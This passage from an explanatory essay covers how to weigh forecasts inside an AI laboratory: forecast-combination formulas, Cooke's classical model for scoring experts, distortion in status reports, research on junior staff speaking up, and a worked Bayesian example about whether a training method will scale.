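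LeCompte reports that Tetlock considered a similar excuse, that hedgehogs were trying to influence events rather than forecast them, and found that this motive was unrelated to accuracy. Tetlock also examined the defence that a forecast was nearly right, or right but mistimed. Giving credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more than the foxes, because the hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap between them. Anyone who accepts Hinton's explanation about timing should also accept it for McLau and for every anonymous account whose prediction was a year too early.

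A list like this can show that particular arguments failed, as LeCun's did, or that a method worked, as Kaplan's did. It can't show whether obscure people forecast better than famous ones, because there are far more obscure people. Suppose each forecaster has a 2% chance of predicting a surprising event. The chance that at least one of ten famous forecasters predicts it is about 18%. Among a thousand obscure forecasters, it is practically certain that someone will, and about twenty can be expected to, even though the two groups are equally good. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock makes the same distinction about hedgehogs, who are over-represented among the most spectacular correct predictions of the past fifty years but are less accurate on average than foxes.

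Being right also makes people famous. Kokotajlo is now one of the best-known forecasters of AI, largely because people remembered his essay, so a list that sorted people by their fame today would count the essay as a successful prediction by a famous person. A reader of Taylor's list suggested having software collect and score every checkable prediction by the hundred most prominent commentators on AI. That would find the forgotten wrong predictions of well-known people. Junior staff's predictions would be much harder to collect, because most are in private conversations and company chat logs.

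## How much weight to give a junior technical opinion

A manager inside a laboratory can ask junior staff for the predictions that outsiders never see, but must then decide how much those predictions should change a forecast that already reflects senior people's opinions. Statisticians treat this as a problem of combining forecasts, which has an exact solution for two people.

### Weighing two forecasts

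Suppose that Ana and Ben, from the imagined laboratory, each predict a benchmark score. Let $s_1$ be the spread (standard deviation) of Ana's errors and $s_2$ the spread of Ben's. Let $r$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If Ana's forecast gets a weight of $w$ and Ben's gets the rest, and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

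$$w^2s_1^2 + (1-w)^2s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_1s_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this error smallest:

$$w = \frac{s_2^2 - r\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r\,s_1s_2}.$$

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces this method to a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger. The table applies the method to three cases.

| Ana's spread | Ben's spread | Correlation | Best weight for Ana | Combined spread | Spread with equal weights |
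|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 68% | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 14% | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |

In the first case, it hardly matters whether Ana gets 68% of the weight or half. In the second, Ana is much less accurate than Ben and shares many of his mistakes, so adding her forecast barely improves on his, and giving it half the weight would make the result worse than Ben's forecast alone. In the third, she is just as inaccurate, but her errors are unrelated to his, so including her forecast cuts the spread from 10 to 8.3. A less accurate person is therefore most useful when their errors are independent. An engineer who has run her own tests can help a better forecaster like Ben more than one who has read the same three papers he has.

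To use the formula, Ben would have to know all three quantities, and even ten past forecasts from each person would be too few to estimate them well. If two people are equally accurate, one person's errors over ten forecasts will look at least 20% larger than the other's about half the time, just by chance. A 20% difference is as large as the gap in the first case.

This is one reason plain averages have been hard to beat in the five decades of research that Wang and colleagues review, most of it on forecasts from statistical models. In one large competition, an equal-weight combination finished third on the yearly data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before anyone can reliably detect a difference in accuracy. Equal weights do worse when one member of the group is very poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation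 for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that plain averaging did well with groups of language models until unreliable models were added.

The formula also assumes that Ben has already corrected any consistent bias, such as habitual optimism about deadlines.

### Cooke's classical model

An organisation without a record of past forecasts can create one by testing people. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the 1980s, the classical model, which analysts have since used on nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. One such question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. For each question, experts give a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of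 containing the answer.

Analysts then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. In a simplified version that counts only misses, an expert whose ranges miss two answers out of ten scores 0.26, and one whose ranges miss four scores 0.013. The other score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can do well by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, regardless of rank or reputation. In the usual version, experts below a threshold of statistical accuracy get no weight.

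The questions analysts care about often can't be scored for decades, so researchers have tested the method on the calibration questions instead. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and on statistical accuracy alone, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on the held-out questions.

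Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the combined medians were from the true answers. Simply averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as using performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using the ranges, and performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the weights seem to come from the same questions used to measure the error.

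Other researchers have found less benefit. The decision analyst Robert Clemen tested the method on 14 studies, and performance weights did better in only 9, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests left out one question at a time, which biases the result against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads exactly half the time, so the two deserve equal weight. If a tester leaves out one tail, the first expert's record looks better and that expert gets four times the weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

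The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, leaving out three questions could move an expert's weight from 0 to 1. Weighting everyone in proportion to their scores may work better. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts and 20 questions, and this method cut the penalty for error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual version, which sets the threshold to get the best score, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing.

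About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, although organisers had checked their credentials. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, reports that weighting experts by their citations worked about as well as weighting them equally, and that in the few studies where experts rated one another, those with higher ratings tended to have worse measured performance. This evidence is thin and the source is weak, but it fits the key-pressing experiment, in which a trial question was a better guide than credentials for everyone except the academics.

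A laboratory could run such a test by asking Ana and Ben to each predict the results of ten old experiments that neither of them worked on or read about. Ten predictions would be enough to show that someone's ranges are far too narrow, but not to distinguish a weight of 68% from one of 50%.

### How an opinion changes on its way up

Ben can't weigh Ana's opinion properly if it changes before he hears it. Suppose she gives a new training method a 60% chance of failing on a large model. Out of deference to her team leader, who chose the method, she says only that she is "a bit worried about stability". The team leader doesn't want to bring Ben bad news and writes "some stability risk". Ben's weekly summary then lists the project as on track, so he never hears Ana's estimate, even though nobody has lied.

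Software companies have this problem too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a study of 56 experienced project managers, who biased 60% of their status reports. The bias was optimistic more than twice as often as pessimistic, so over 40% of all the reports were too optimistic. If three managers in a chain each added optimism to 40% of the reports they passed on, independently of one another, only about one report in five would reach the top without added optimism.

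Managers admitted to more bias when the person they reported to had more power over their careers. One employee said that telling an executive to drop a project he had championed for years would be "career suicide". *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals working on government computer systems, found more bias on projects that were large, important and loosely controlled, and a laboratory's biggest training run is at least large and important.

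Executives may also ignore a warning that does reach them. Consultants warned in late March 2013 about many of the problems that later crippled HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, and some senior White House officials heard about their report in April. The site still opened in October and promptly failed. Junior engineers rarely have an official role, such as auditor, that involves reporting problems, and MIT Sloan Management Review cites an experiment in which people were more likely to ignore a warning from someone without such a role.

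### Experiments on speaking up

How senior people behave can strongly affect whether junior people speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), researchers taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each student assist in a simulated operation. The senior surgeon told a random half of the students things like "Your opinion is important" and the other half things like "Do what I say." Later the surgeon deliberately told them to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the other group.

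The students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so they could be fairly sure they were right. Ana can't be that sure about a forecast, so encouragement might have less effect on her.

Training junior people to be braver seems less promising. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) tested a workshop on speaking up, and those who attended did not speak up more in a simulated operation.

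The largest of these experiments, reported in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022), covered more than 1,000 teams with over 7,000 employees at a global healthcare company. The researchers encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and varied what the meetings were about. They found that meetings about employees' own needs increased psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without being punished for it. Meetings about getting tasks done helped only where psychological safety was already moderate. None of these experiments measured whether managers made better forecasts as a result.

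### Private estimates, polls and the Delphi method

Even in a friendly meeting, Ana may change her estimate after hearing Ben's, which can improve her forecast but make the group's worse. If their errors are independent and each has a spread of 10, the average of their forecasts has a spread of 7.1. If Ana hears Ben's number first and moves halfway towards it, her own spread falls to 7.1, but the spread of their average rises to 7.9 because Ben's forecast now makes up three-quarters of it.

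Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this effect on Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students forecast company earnings. The researchers hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users, then revealed them and allowed revisions. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, and less accurate for two. The users with the most influence over others were no more accurate than anyone else.

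Estimize was convinced and began hiding forecasts from everyone. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Huang works, the site's average forecast beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see other forecasts and 64% when they couldn't. Asking for private estimates first takes almost no effort and has the best evidence of these remedies.

Anonymous polls should also help people who fear retaliation, but only if they believe the polls are anonymous. Fortune (2024) reports that many employees, especially young ones, don't believe this and hold back their real opinions. In a team of six they may be right, since everyone will recognise the answer of the only person who has tested the method. Anonymity also stops junior people from building a record that would earn their opinions more weight later. Someone outside the reporting line could solve this by keeping a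 private record of names and scores. There is little direct evidence that anonymous polls improve forecasts inside companies. The closest evidence is the success of prediction markets at Google and Ford, but those markets also paid people for being right.

In the Delphi method, participants give estimates anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, often for several rounds. The method began at RAND in the late 1940s. In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments in which students answered some 350 almanac-style questions. Face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. But the questions were about known facts rather than future events, and later studies of Delphi disagree, partly because researchers have used the name for quite different procedures.

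Discussion can also make estimates more accurate, as it did at the Norwegian web company. The IDEA protocol, a newer version of Delphi, keeps that benefit by having people estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate alone again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used it with cybersecurity experts. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) added practice questions and brought in superforecasters to challenge the experts' reasoning. Nobody yet knows how accurate the resulting estimates of AI risk are.

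### Will the method work on a larger model?

Suppose a new training method needs 20% less computing power than the old one on models with 1 billion parameters (adjustable values). Ben, the research director, wants to use it on a model with 30 billion. Ana, a junior engineer, thinks the saving will disappear at that size.

They first need a question they can score. They agree that the method "works" if the new model matches the error of last spring's 30-billion-parameter model on a fixed test, using at least 10% less computing power. A colleague who reports to neither of them then asks each of them different questions.

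| Questions for Ana | Questions for Ben |
|---|---|
| At which sizes have you tested the method, and did the saving shrink as the models grew? | Of the last ten methods that worked on small models, how many worked on large ones? |
| Did you tune the old method as carefully as the new one? | Have other teams had results that Ana hasn't seen? |
| Which runs failed, and did the team's report include them? | Have you promised anyone this model by a certain date? |

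Ana's questions are about things she has seen herself, while Ben's draw on his wider view of the laboratory. His last question may reveal a reason for optimism unrelated to the method.

Before they talk, each sends the colleague a probability, the date and their main reason. Ana gives the method a 30% chance of working and Ben gives it 70%. In the discussion, Ben learns that the saving was 25% on even smaller models, so it has already begun to shrink. Ana learns that another team has fixed a similar problem. They then privately revise their probabilities, Ana to 35% and Ben to 55%. The colleague keeps both sets, because Ana may have raised hers out of politeness. Since neither has a past record, the plain average of the new probabilities, 45%, is a reasonable forecast.

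A cheap test could settle much of the disagreement. Training a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the data takes about 1% of the computing power, so they plan a run with 3 billion parameters and count a saving of 15% or more as a pass. Before the run, they agree that a pass has an 80% chance if the method will work at full size and a 30% chance if it won't. Bayes' rule then tells them how to update, by multiplying the odds by the ratio of those chances:

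$$\text{after a pass: } \frac{45}{55}\times\frac{0.8}{0.3} = 2.18, \qquad \text{after a fail: } \frac{45}{55}\times\frac{0.2}{0.7} = 0.23.$$

A pass would raise the forecast from 45% to 69%, and a fail would lower it to 19%. They chose these numbers in advance, so neither of them can dismiss the result afterwards.

Suppose the small run passes, Ben goes ahead, and the method fails at full size. On their first private forecasts, Ana's Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.49. The gap is large, but it comes from only one result. Someone who had thought Ana's and Ben's probabilities equally likely to be right should now favour hers by 7 to 3.

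If they disagreed by the same margin about ten unrelated methods, and Ana's forecast was closer to the outcome seven times, the odds in her favour would be $(7/3)^{7-3}$, or about 30 to 1. Ben should then give her opinion most of the weight on whether training methods will scale, but not on when the next data centre will open.
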